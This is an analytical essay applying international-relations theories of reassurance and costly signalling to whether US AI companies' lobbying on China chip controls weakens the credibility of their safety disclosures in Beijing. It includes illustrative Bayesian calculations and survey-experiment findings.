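# How US AI companies' advocacy on China affects the reassurance their safety disclosures offer

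## Reassurance between states and what AI companies publish

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and a few other American companies train some of the world's most capable general-purpose AI models. They also publish a good deal about the dangers of those models, including test results, descriptions of safeguards and accounts of things that went wrong. Foreign governments can read all of this, and one that worries about American AI might be somewhat reassured by evidence that its builders are careful. But the same companies also try to shape US policy towards China, for instance on the sale of advanced chips. Whether this advocacy undermines the reassurance depends partly on how one state interprets information coming out of another, which scholars of international politics have long studied.

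### The security dilemma

Governments cannot see each other's intentions, and much of what a government does to protect itself would also help it to attack. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the classic treatment, defines the dilemma as a situation in which policies that make one state safer tend to make others less safe. Suppose a country fears raids across its border and holds a large military exercise nearby. Its neighbour sees the tanks, cannot tell whether the exercise is practice for defence or invasion, and calls up its reserves. The first country takes the call-up as proof that it was right to worry. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later assessment of Jervis's argument, stresses that this process can lead states into competition and even war although their basic goals are compatible.

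Reassurance is action or information that leads another state to see one's intentions or programmes as less threatening than it had feared. In the example, the first country could invite its neighbour's officers to watch the exercise, so that they could count the tanks and see which way the units moved instead of guessing. Governments regularly took such steps during the Cold War and called them confidence-building measures. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) lists crisis hotlines, exchanges of data on troop movements and on-site monitoring as other examples.

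Scholars disagree about how far states can reassure each other. Jervis argued that cooperation becomes more likely when being exploited does little harm, when mutual cooperation brings large gains, and when each side expects the other to cooperate. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, is more pessimistic and argues that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. If Rosato is right, a company's safety publications would probably not reassure Beijing much, so its lobbying would have little reassurance to undermine.

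### What the companies disclose

The US government cannot offer reassurance about frontier AI models the way an army can about its own tanks, because private companies train the models, run most of the tests and decide what to publish. Most of what outsiders know about the risks of these models therefore comes from the companies. Shoker and colleagues, a group that included staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, pointed out in 2023 that because most developers are not governments, many confidence-building measures for AI would have to involve parties other than governments, and developers could carry out some of them alone. Their list included publishing documentation about models and sharing reports of incidents. They also noted that companies might agree to this because safety research is largely separate from performance research, so a company can show how it tests for danger without showing rivals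 how it improved the model.

The most familiar disclosure is the system card, which a developer issues with a new model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers now commonly use these cards to publish the results of pre-release tests and basic facts about training and limitations. A foreign government can learn from a card whether the model gave useful help with, say, hacking or weapons, and what safeguards the company added. Risk reports and broader transparency reports show how the company's managers judge danger and what they do when a test goes badly. Incident reports describe actual failures, and they may be more believable because they are embarrassing. According to the theory of costly signals, an admission that hurts the sender is harder to fake. Evaluations by people who do not work for the developer help a reader decide how far to trust the other disclosures.

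All of this concerns models and companies. Readers can't learn from a system card what Washington would do with a long lead in AI, or how the armed forces use a model once they have it. A company could test its models carefully while its government used them in ways that Beijing would find very threatening.

The companies' disclosures also leave gaps about their own conduct. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers increasingly use highly capable models in-house to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. A rival government would presumably want to know about those models most of all. Laws such as California's SB 53 now require developers to report some information about risks, but part of it goes privately to regulators, so a reader in Beijing cannot see it.

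Redaction can also weaken reassurance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's promise to publish, for major releases, the scope of its testing, its evaluations of dangerous capabilities and its reasons for going ahead. OpenAI keeps the right to redact or summarise this information to protect safety or intellectual property. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a trade-off between transparency and security, in which openness builds trust but also informs people who would use the knowledge to do harm. The trade-off is real, but a suspicious reader cannot tell whether a redaction hides dangerous information or a bad test result.

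### Chips and export controls

Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of simple calculations, and advanced AI chips do many of them at once. A chip's performance depends on how fast it calculates and how fast it moves data to and from memory. Developers need these chips both to train models and to run them for users. Few companies supply the leading chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs many of them, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them. A government with power over that supply can slow a rival's AI development.

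The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical essay from 2025, traces the US controls partly to "compute governance", the idea that restricting hardware is a way to govern AI development. People concerned with AI safety did much to spread the idea. According to the essay, an early worry about misuse by anyone then became a worry about China in particular. That history is one reason the same policy can look like a safety measure to its supporters and like containment to a Chinese reader.

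As of early December 2026, US rules keep the most advanced chips out of China, allow sales of an older model, the Nvidia H200, under licence, and restrict Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first sweeping controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sees a long-term trend towards tighter control since then, with many departures from it. One was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in its last days and the Trump administration declined to enforce.

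The H200 decision went the other way. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the chip, as the Bureau recalled in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Before the change, officials started from a presumption that they would refuse a licence. Since 15 January 2026 they have judged each application on its merits, provided that the chip falls below set ceilings for processing power and memory speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) attaches several conditions:

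- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- The exports must not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must check the chips' performance before export.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, so that barred parties cannot use the chips remotely.

Sales have been modest compared with what Washington approved, partly because the Chinese government wants its companies to depend less on American technology and runs an import licensing system. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries only in August. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026, carrying Reuters reporting) said that in November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing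 had withheld approval for large-scale imports, while several big Chinese internet companies had obtained around 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive told investors that the shipments had stopped, and gave no reason.

A Chinese company can also rent computing power from a data centre abroad. US lawmakers had complained about this route for some time, the Associated Press reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows it. According to Morrison Foerster, a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or other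 countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the regulators' measure of computing power. The January ceiling for a single chip was 21,000 units, so around 570 chips of that strength would reach the threshold, very few by the standards of frontier training. The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but excludes many American-owned customers there, and formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule.

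The US government has been open about its purpose. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau presented the November rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions. The rule itself, as quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), refers more bluntly to hindering companies from "countries of concern" in training advanced models. Even the January rule, which loosened the controls, refers to the need to maintain American "technological superiority". Chinese officials can therefore learn the US government's aims from its own statements, which makes it harder to tell how much a company's lobbying adds to their suspicions.

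### How distillation works

American companies also complain about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next word or word fragment and then picking one. After "take the tablets with", a good model might give "water" 70 per cent, "food" 25 per cent and "gravel" practically nothing. These probabilities are more informative than ordinary training text, which contains only the word its author wrote, because they show which alternatives were nearly as good and which were absurd.

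In the textbook version, a large "teacher" model supplies these probabilities and a smaller "student" model learns to match them. If *p*(*w*) is the teacher's probability for the word *w* and *q*(*w*) is the student's, training adjusts the student so as to reduce

−Σ *p*(*w*) log *q*(*w*),

where the sum runs over all candidate words. The quantity is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

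A company has full access to the probabilities its own models produce, but outside customers usually see little more than the finished text, so outsiders have to use a cruder approach. They send the teacher model a huge number of questions, save the answers, and train the student model to reproduce them as if a human expert had written them. If the answers include worked steps, the student can also learn some of the method. The student never receives the teacher's parameters, and its developer still needs a decent model to start from. Safeguards may not carry over, because the training examples may contain no refusals for the student to copy.

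This became a diplomatic issue because of its scale and concealment. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* describes operations that sent millions of queries to models such as Claude and Gemini. It also reports on an April 2026 White House memo in which officials accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to avoid detection.

Developers routinely distil an expensive model of their own into a smaller one that is cheaper to run. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that distillation is not illegal and is common elsewhere in the world. China's Commerce Ministry calls it a neutral technique that American companies use too, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run *Global Times*. Beijing has also made a similar accusation against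 American companies, according to AFP's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). Distillation is unauthorised when it breaks the terms on which the provider sells access. The training procedure may be the same whether or not the distillation is authorised, so one cannot tell from the procedure alone whether anyone did wrong.

Distillation can also weaken chip controls, because a developer that trains on a stronger model's answers gets some of the benefit of computing that somebody else paid for. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output while China was trying to offset the limits on chips. A company that wants chip controls to work therefore has a reason to want unauthorised distillation stopped, apart from any wish to protect its product.

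### The question

Suppose an official in Beijing reads two documents from the same American company. In a system card, the company reports that testers tried to get dangerous help from a new model and mostly failed. In a submission to Washington, it asks for tighter chip controls on China. The official might give the card less weight than an identical card from a company that had kept quiet about China, either because they doubt it is true or because they believe it but still see the company as a rival, however careful it is. The submission may also make no difference, because the official judges American AI by other things, such as the export rules themselves, the military's use of the models, or whether anyone outside the company can check the tests.

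## How a hostile message changes the reading of a reassuring one

A careful company and one that only wants to look careful could publish the same system card, so an official in Beijing has to work out which kind of company wrote it. Since the Cold War, scholars of international politics have studied what makes a message believable when the sender might have a reason to lie, mostly with governments and armies in mind. Their work helps show how much a second, hostile message from the same company could weaken the reassurance offered by the first.

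### Cheap talk and costly signals

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Robert Jervis distinguished signals, which an actor can send easily, from indices, which are too hard to fake or too closely tied to the actor's basic character (Snyder, *Robert Jervis*, 2000). For example, a government's promise not to attack is a signal, while a lack of fuel for its tanks is an index.

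Scholars now usually distinguish cheap talk from costly signals. Cheap talk is a statement that any sender can make without giving anything up, whatever its intentions. A costly signal is an act with drawbacks that would deter a sender with other intentions from imitating it. A system card contains some of each. Any company can write that it takes safety seriously, but a reckless one would be less willing to publish embarrassing results or let outsiders look for them.

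*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) divides costly signals by when the sender bears the cost. A government sinks costs when it bears them at the outset, for instance by mobilising troops. It ties its hands when it makes a public commitment that voters would punish it for breaking, so it bears the cost only if it breaks its word. An AI company sinks costs when it spends months testing a model before release. It ties its hands when it publicly promises not to release a model that fails a certain test, though the promise is worth little unless somebody would notice a breach and penalise the company for it.

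A reassuring signal has to be one that a dishonest sender would be deterred from sending, as Yoder (2026) stresses in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, but sending it need not hurt an honest sender. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, built a formal theory of when such reassurance is possible, which Yoder and Haynes (2020) later tested in the laboratory. The theory's central result is that trustworthy actors can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

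A much simplified version shows the idea. Let *T* be what a trustworthy sender would gain from the other side's trust, *U* what an untrustworthy sender would gain, and *c* the cost of the signal. The reader can use the signal to tell the two apart only if

*U* < *c* < *T*.

If the cost *c* of sending a signal is less than careful and reckless companies would each gain from it, both send it and the reader learns nothing. If *c* is more than either would gain, neither sends it. A system card costs an AI company little compared with what a reputation for care is worth, so a reckless company would probably publish one too. Holding back a finished, profitable model for months after a bad test would be more informative.

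Yoder argues that reassuring a rival is generally harder than making a threat credible. A leader who will fight can threaten war in public without giving anything up, since they never expect to back down, but reassuring a rival usually means sacrificing something, such as troops the country might need against somebody else. Voters are also less likely to punish a leader for breaking a conciliatory promise to a rival than for failing to carry out a threat.

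Shifts in power make reassurance harder still, because a rising state has good reason to behave well while it is weak, whatever it may want once it is strong. An official in Beijing could likewise reason that careful conduct with today's AI models is weak evidence of what American companies, or Washington, would do with much stronger ones.

Another school holds that the official should set both documents aside and look at capabilities. Yarhi-Milo (2013, *In the Eye of the Beholder*) cites Charles Glaser's *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010) for the argument that large changes in a state's arms policy, such as a unilateral cut, reveal something about its ability to fight and therefore about whether it intends to. By similar reasoning, a state that wants only security could show this by buying weapons that are good for defence and poor for attack. Yoder points out that this fails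 when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, which is often the case with the leading weapons of a period.

Reassurance looks particularly hard with AI, because the same chips, and often the same model, can help to defend a computer network or to attack one. An official who judges a rival by its capabilities would therefore care much more about how much computing power America has and what its armed forces do with it than about system cards or lobbying letters.

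### Applying the theory to AI companies

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) was an early attempt to apply such ideas to AI developers. It examines how hard it is to send a signal without doing the thing it is supposed to show, and how the same signal can mean different things in different contexts. Later that year, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner treated the subject more fully in *Decoding Intentions*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They applied four mechanisms from the scholarly literature to AI, as the table shows. These were Fearon's two and two more from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*.

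| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Examples in AI from CSET |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tying hands | Only on breaking a public commitment | Public promises to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At the outset | Licensing requirements, large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later, over a period | Continuing verification, accounting for the use of chips in data centres |
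| Reducible costs | At the outset, with a chance to recover some of the money | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

Most of these examples demand more of a company than a system card does, and several would need a government's help. One of CSET's case studies, on companies' release of language models, treats OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 as a rather unsuccessful signal of the company's commitment to safety and Anthropic's conduct as a better one. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time, which makes the criticism more striking but also put Toner in an unusual position. In any case, a company can publish a long and informative document without convincing people that it is careful.

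CSET also notes that signals sent together may reinforce or contradict each other, and that officials who lack context may misread them. How much a contradiction matters depends on what the reader already believed and how surprising each message is, and it can be roughly estimated.

### A worked example

Suppose the official is weighing two hypotheses. The first is that the American AI effort is restrained, meaning that it aims at safe development and Washington would not use a lead to subdue China. The second is that the effort seeks dominance. The official starts with odds of 1:1, which is a 50 per cent probability of restraint. The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

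Each new observation has a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under the other. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The official first reads the system card. They think there is an 80 per cent chance that a card this frank would appear if the American effort were restrained, and a 40 per cent chance if it sought dominance. The card is twice as likely under restraint, so the odds of restraint become 2:1 and the official's belief in it rises to 67 per cent.

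The official then reads the company's submission in favour of tighter chip controls. They judge such a submission 30 per cent likely under restraint and 75 per cent likely under dominance, a ratio of 0.4. The odds of restraint fall from 2 to 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and the official's belief in restraint falls to 44 per cent, leaving them more suspicious than before they read anything.

This calculation leaves the card's own ratio at 2. But the submission might also change how the official reads the card. Perhaps they now see it as advertising, which a company seeking influence in Washington would publish almost regardless of what the American effort was for. In symbols, if *D* is the disclosure, *A* the advocacy and *H* a hypothesis,

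P(*D* and *A* | *H*) = P(*A* | *H*) × P(*D* | *A*, *H*),

so the official has to ask how likely the card was from a company that also lobbies like this. If the card's ratio falls to 1.2 for that reason, the odds are 1.2 × 0.4 = 0.48 and belief in restraint drops to 32 per cent.

The difference between 44 and 32 per cent matters for the claim that advocacy undermines disclosure. With the advocacy and no card, belief would have been 29 per cent. If the card keeps its ratio of 2, it still adds about 16 percentage points, so the advocacy lowers belief but the card is as persuasive as before. If the official treats the card as advertising, it adds only about 4 points, and only in that case has the advocacy made the disclosure itself less believable.

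The official may also learn very little from the lobbying. Beijing can read the export rules, and it may have expected an American AI company to support them whatever the ultimate aims of the American effort. If that makes the ratio for the advocacy 0.9, the odds after both documents are 1.8 and the official's belief in restraint is 64 per cent, slightly below the 67 per cent after the card alone.

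The effect also depends on the official's initial belief. Using the ratios of 2 and 0.4, an official who starts with a 10 per cent belief in restraint would go to 18 per cent after the card and down to 8 per cent after the advocacy. This official was never very reassured, so the company had less reassurance to lose.

Real officials may not follow Bayes' rule. Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, collected evidence that decision-makers fit new information into the theories they already hold, especially when the information is ambiguous. He thought this was often reasonable, because nobody could learn anything if they revised their whole picture of the world after every odd fact. But he also thought that officials are more often too closed to new information than too open to it. They explain away unwelcome facts more easily when the facts arrive one at a time than when they arrive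 together. System cards arrive one model at a time, which probably makes them easier to explain away.

Yarhi-Milo goes further and argues that some decision-makers don't change their minds even after a costly signal. Hawks tend to conclude that a reassuring act is a deception, or that the adversary did it for economic or domestic reasons. For such a reader, the card's ratio was about 1 from the start, so there was no reassurance for the company's lobbying to reduce.

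### The model, the company and the state

So far the example has used a single question, whether the American AI effort is restrained. In practice the official has to form beliefs about at least three things: whether a model is safe, what the company intends, and what the US government intends. A system card is mostly about the model and hardly at all about the government. A submission on chip controls is no evidence about whether a model would help somebody make a weapon, but it may be evidence of the company's aims and, less directly, of the government's.

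Yoder describes a similar difficulty between states, which he calls issue ambiguity. China's push for control of the South China Sea could reflect a concern with natural resources, national identity, military power or trade routes. Washington cares much more about some of these than others, and it may not be able to tell from China's behaviour whether the issue is one that matters to it. Beijing likewise can't tell whether an American company that is careful with its own products is careful about anything else.

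How little a card might reveal about the state depends on how closely the official thinks the two go together. Suppose they put the chance that the company is careful at 60 per cent if Washington is restrained and 50 per cent if it seeks dominance. Suppose also that a careful company would publish such a card with a probability of 80 per cent and a careless one with a probability of 20 per cent. The chance of seeing the card is then

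- 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56 if Washington is restrained, and
- 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50 if it seeks dominance.

If the official starts with even odds on Washington's aims, the card raises their belief that the company is careful from 55 to 83 per cent, but their belief that Washington is restrained only from 50 to 53 per cent. This is because they think the card is only 1.12 times as likely under a restrained government as under a dominance-seeking one (0.56/0.50). For that ratio to reach 2, as in the earlier example, the official would have to think that a company was certain to be careful under a restrained government and had only a one-in-three chance of being careful under a dominance-seeking one. That is a strong connection, so the earlier example probably overstated the card's effect on beliefs about Washington.

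The two documents need not contradict each other. The official could believe that the model is well behaved, that the company tests it honestly, and that Washington wants to use American AI to keep China down. Evidence that American models reliably do what they are told could even worry Beijing a little, since such models are more useful to a hostile government than erratic ones. But Beijing presumably also fears accidents with American AI, and good evidence about safety addresses that fear whatever Washington's aims are.

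### How advocacy could weaken a disclosure

The two messages sometimes conflict. For example, a company might publish a promise to pause if its tests show serious danger, and then tell Washington that America must not fall behind China. A reader will wonder which statement the company would act on if a dangerous result came at a bad moment in the race. The promise binds the company only if an American audience would punish a breach. If the company persuades Americans that falling behind would be a disaster, they become more willing to forgive a breach. This problem affects promises about the future much more than test results the company has already published.

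Advocacy can also change what motive the reader sees behind the disclosure. The official might decide that the company advertises its caution to win contracts from Washington and be treated there as the responsible party in a contest with China. Jervis warns that people overlook how often the evidence for their theory fits another theory equally well. When the Germans sent ships towards Norway in 1940, British and Norwegian observers already expected a breakout into the Atlantic and took the ships' course as confirmation, though it fitted an invasion just as well. A frank system card likewise fits both sincere concern and clever marketing, and the lobbying may affect which explanation the reader thinks of.

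Companies may not notice that their advocacy on China changes how readers there interpret their safety disclosures. According to Jervis, people who have spent a long time on a decision tend to think its message will be clear to others. Staff who worked for months on safety tests know why they did it, and may expect the reason to be just as clear to a reader in Beijing who has just finished the same company's submission on chips.

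Third, the advocacy may make the company look like part of the American state. Jervis proposed that governments generally see other countries as more centralised and coordinated than they are. In the late 1880s Washington and Berlin tried to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume that the other's agents were following orders, and became more suspicious. An official in Beijing could make the same mistake when a company asks for a policy and Washington then adopts it.

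*Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* shows in a formal model how private firms can help governments reassure each other. If firms spend heavily because they expect cooperation, leaders who don't intend to cooperate are reluctant to mislead them, which makes leaders' friendly words more believable. By similar reasoning, if American companies that know Washington well are preparing for a long rivalry, Beijing has some reason to think that Washington is too. This inference is weaker than the paper's, because lobbying costs a firm far less than rebuilding its business.

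Finally, Chinese officials differ among themselves, and those who already favour confrontation can quote an American company's most hostile sentence in an internal argument, whether or not they have read its safety work. Yarhi-Milo used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to compare how American and British leaders and intelligence services judged Soviet and Nazi intentions. Leaders often gave more weight to vivid information than to duller but more reliable information, while intelligence services concentrated on military inventories. A line about beating China is more vivid than a table of test results, so it might persuade leaders more. But the vivid evidence in that research came largely from leaders' personal meetings with their opponents, so the research supports this point about quotations only loosely.

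### Objections

Even if Beijing should discount a company's safety statements because they are easy to make, it may have reason to take the company's lobbying more seriously. A submission to Washington is also easy to write, but a statement can still carry information when making it has consequences. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) argues that a state's threats can be informative because they risk a breach in relations that a less determined state would rather avoid. A company that calls for controls on China similarly risks losing Chinese customers and goodwill.

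This answers the objection better for some companies than for others. A company that sells nothing in China has few customers there to lose, and one that competes with Chinese developers may profit from controls on them. Beijing would expect such lobbying from a self-interested firm and would learn little from it about whether the American effort as a whole seeks dominance. In the worked example, the ratio for the advocacy would then be closer to 0.9 than to 0.4.

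Companies also do not speak for states. CSET warns that private firms may have interests at odds with those of the countries where they are based, and events in 2026 support this. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) refers to a legal battle between the Pentagon and Anthropic, and to a directive of 5 June that told government agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Anyone who followed that dispute would find it hard to believe that Anthropic speaks for the administration. But OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models that summer, reportedly at the government's request.

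Using this objection to defend the companies also weakens the reassurance their safety disclosures offer. If a company's lobbying is not evidence of Washington's intentions because the company is independent, its careful testing is not evidence of them either. The closer an official thinks the company and the government are, the more weight the official should give both documents.

The remaining objection is that openness about rivalry might make a company more believable on safety. A company that openly asks for controls on China, and still publishes unflattering facts about its own models, is at least not telling every audience what it wants to hear. If it wanted only to charm Beijing, it would keep quiet about chips. *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2010) offers some support for this objection. When two states bargain over two issues at once, statements alone can greatly change what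 each believes. Yoder explains that a state that admits to caring more about one issue gives up its chance of winning on the other, which makes the admission credible.

The parallel is imperfect, because Trager's states are making demands and the company is supposed to be reassuring someone. Yoder argues that reassurance reverses the incentives, and that a hostile sender will try to hide what it cares about most. If the advocacy has a ratio of 0.4, candour would also have to raise the card's ratio from 2 to 5 before the official believed in American restraint as much as if the company had said nothing about China. On the narrower question of whether the model is safe, the advocacy may have a ratio of about 1, in which case even a small gain in credibility from candour would leave the company better off.

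## What experiments show about mixed and costly signals

The worked example used invented numbers, but experiments provide some real measurements. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to groups that read slightly different versions of the same scenario. Because the assignment is random, a large difference between the groups' answers probably comes from the difference in wording. Political scientists have used this method to study how people interpret threats and reassurances from foreign states. Most of the subjects were Americans, and none of the experiments described here involved an AI company.

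### Who is reassured

Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, studied reactions to the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. In two survey experiments on the American public, the people who least needed reassurance were the most likely to change their minds, so the concession divided opinion further. In theory, a costly signal like this should reassure people who fear the country sending it.

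This is hard to reconcile with everyone applying Bayes' rule to the same signal in the same way. If a signal has a likelihood ratio of 2 for everybody, someone who is 20 per cent confident of the other side's good intentions should become 33 per cent confident, while someone who starts at 80 per cent should rise only to 89, so the distrustful person should move more. Kertzer and colleagues found roughly the reverse, which they attribute to motivated scepticism, the tendency to accept information that fits one's general outlook and dismiss information that does not. If Chinese officials react in the same way, a system card mostly reassures those who were already fairly relaxed about American AI.

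Experts in one country may also disagree about the same foreign signal. *The Elusive Consensus* (Lin and Ralston 2026) reports a December 2022 survey of 1,270 American foreign policy experts, including former officials from three administrations, and 1,931 members of the public. Everyone read that China's foreign minister had called worries about Chinese infrastructure projects in Africa overstated. Some were given no reason, while others read that China was waiving and restructuring African debts, that the projects could benefit America too, or that America invested in Africa in much the same way. The survey found only weak evidence of an American consensus, either on how threatening China is or on how to interpret its signals. Beijing's experts may be just as divided about an American company, although the Chinese government has more power to make them sound united.

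### How much the cost of a signal matters

The experiments in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* tested whether people find a signal more believable when it costs the sender more. In December 2017, Quek recruited 1,707 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They read about Country X, which threatened Country Z with war over territory, and judged how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). Each person read about one of the four mechanisms described earlier, with a cost to X of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". The table gives the average scores.

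| Mechanism | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the mechanisms, a cheap signal was no more believable than a free one. The scores were slightly lower, but the difference could be due to chance. Quek suggests that a cheap signal may reveal that the sender is unwilling to pay for a more expensive one. If reassurance works the same way, an AI company gains little by adding an inexpensive safety gesture to a statement that it is careful.

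Costless signals still had some effect, however. In the sunk-cost experiment, 54 per cent of the people who read about a costless threat found it credible. In Quek's earlier experiments, which were games with real incentives, about half of the players gave way to such a threat. Readers will therefore not necessarily ignore a company's safety statement, even if it is cheap talk.

Instalment costs raised the score from 4.00 to 4.35, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.147). The effect may be small because people discount costs that a sender will pay later and might avoid. This is less encouraging for companies that hope to reassure people through long-term monitoring, since continuing verification, one of CSET's examples of a signal in AI, also spreads its costs over time. Reducible costs did much better, and even a cost of 2 raised the score by almost a full point. In that experiment,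 X got its money back if it carried out the threat, which gave it another reason to do so. An equivalent for an AI company might be an expensive investment in testing that pays off only if the company keeps its promise to test.

The four scores for a cost of zero should be similar, since X pays nothing in any of them, yet they range from 3.11 to 4.45. Small changes in wording evidently mattered about as much as large changes in cost, so comparing scores within a row is safer than comparing them between rows. Another limitation is that the experiments concerned threats. As Yoder argues, reassurance is generally harder, so the scores might exaggerate what a company could achieve by spending more on a reassuring signal.

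### When words and conduct point in different directions

*Can Rising Powers Reassure?* (Powers and Strange, 2023) reports the experiment closest to the case of a company that publishes careful safety work and also lobbies against China. The experiment varied what a country did separately from what its leaders said. In 2021, Powers and Strange surveyed 813 people who worked for American foreign policy think tanks and advocacy groups, and 551 members of the public. Respondents read about an unnamed undemocratic country with a fast-growing economy and a large foreign aid programme. In half of the versions, the country followed international good practice, for example by checking whether its projects helped ordinary people and publishing details of its spending. In the other half, it did neither, and its money mostly helped wealthy and well-connected people. The country's leaders either said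 they were satisfied with their influence in the main international economic institutions or firmly demanded more.

Conduct had a much larger effect than words. Among the think-tank and advocacy staff, 30 per cent saw the country as a threat to US national security when its aid followed good practice, and 56 per cent when it did not. Changing the leaders' words moved the share only from 39 to 46 per cent. These averages don't show how conduct and words worked together, so the next table gives the share who saw a threat in each combination. The figures for good practice are calculated from the averages that Powers and Strange report, assuming groups of equal size.

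| Conduct | Leaders sound satisfied | Leaders sound dissatisfied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aid follows good practice | about 22% | about 37% |
| Aid violates good practice | 57% | 56% |

Good conduct lowered the share who saw a threat by about 35 percentage points when the leaders sounded satisfied, but only about 19 points when they sounded dissatisfied. Unfriendly words therefore removed nearly half of the reassurance that good conduct provided. This is some evidence that a second message can make a first one less reassuring, as well as adding a worry of its own. It is also evidence against the stronger claim that unfriendly words cancel good conduct entirely.

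What this implies for AI companies depends on which of their activities count as conduct and which count as words. If safety testing is conduct and lobbying is words, a company that tests carefully and lobbies against China is like the country in the top right cell, and its testing still reassures people quite a lot. But Powers and Strange presented the country's good practice as a fact, while a reader of a system card usually has only the company's account of what it did, so the card may work more like a leader's speech. And if lobbying helps to bring about chip controls, a Chinese reader may well regard it as conduct. On this second reading, the company resembles the country in the bottom left cell, where friendly words made no detectable difference.

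Outside checks on the tests could determine which reading applies, because they give the reader a reason to believe the company really did the testing. Such checks would matter more than a longer or friendlier card.

Members of the public reacted similarly, though conduct moved them less, by 17 points instead of 27. Powers and Strange (2025) reached the same main conclusions in the final version, published in the *Journal of Peace Research*.

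The experiment also shows that people can change their opinion of a country without becoming more willing to make concessions to it. Good conduct raised the share of staff who would give the country more influence in international institutions from 39 to 63 per cent. Statements of satisfaction raised it by about 2 points, which could be due to chance. Even if a friendlier tone from American AI companies made Chinese readers feel safer, it might not make them more willing to slow China's AI programme.

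In the survey experiments in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks 2019), Americans were more confident in a peace overture from a hawkish president than from a dovish one. This is weak support for the idea that lobbying against China makes a company's safety disclosures more credible in Beijing, because the respondents were judging their own leader. They could reasonably assume that a hawk would not give too much away to a foreign country, which would not reassure people in that country.

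### Experiments with Chinese respondents

Experiments in China are more relevant to the readers who matter here, although they were designed for slightly different questions. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek ran parallel survey experiments in China and the United States for *Perspective Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking* (2024). They found signs in both publics of the thinking that drives a security dilemma. They also found that a common remedy, asking people to look at the situation from the other side's position, could backfire.

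Imagining the other side's perspective can fail as a remedy because people rely on what they already believe about that side. A Chinese official who tries to imagine why an American company supports chip controls might conclude that the company fears an uncontrolled race, or that it wants China to lose. A company can't assume that thinking harder about its motives will make a foreign reader see them more favorably.

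An experiment during the US-China trade war deals more directly with American language. It found that describing an outcome as a win could reduce public disapproval of the Chinese government for easing the conflict, according to the summary on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page. But Americans who called the outcome their own win could undermine the Chinese government's attempt to calm things down, even if America was the side backing down.

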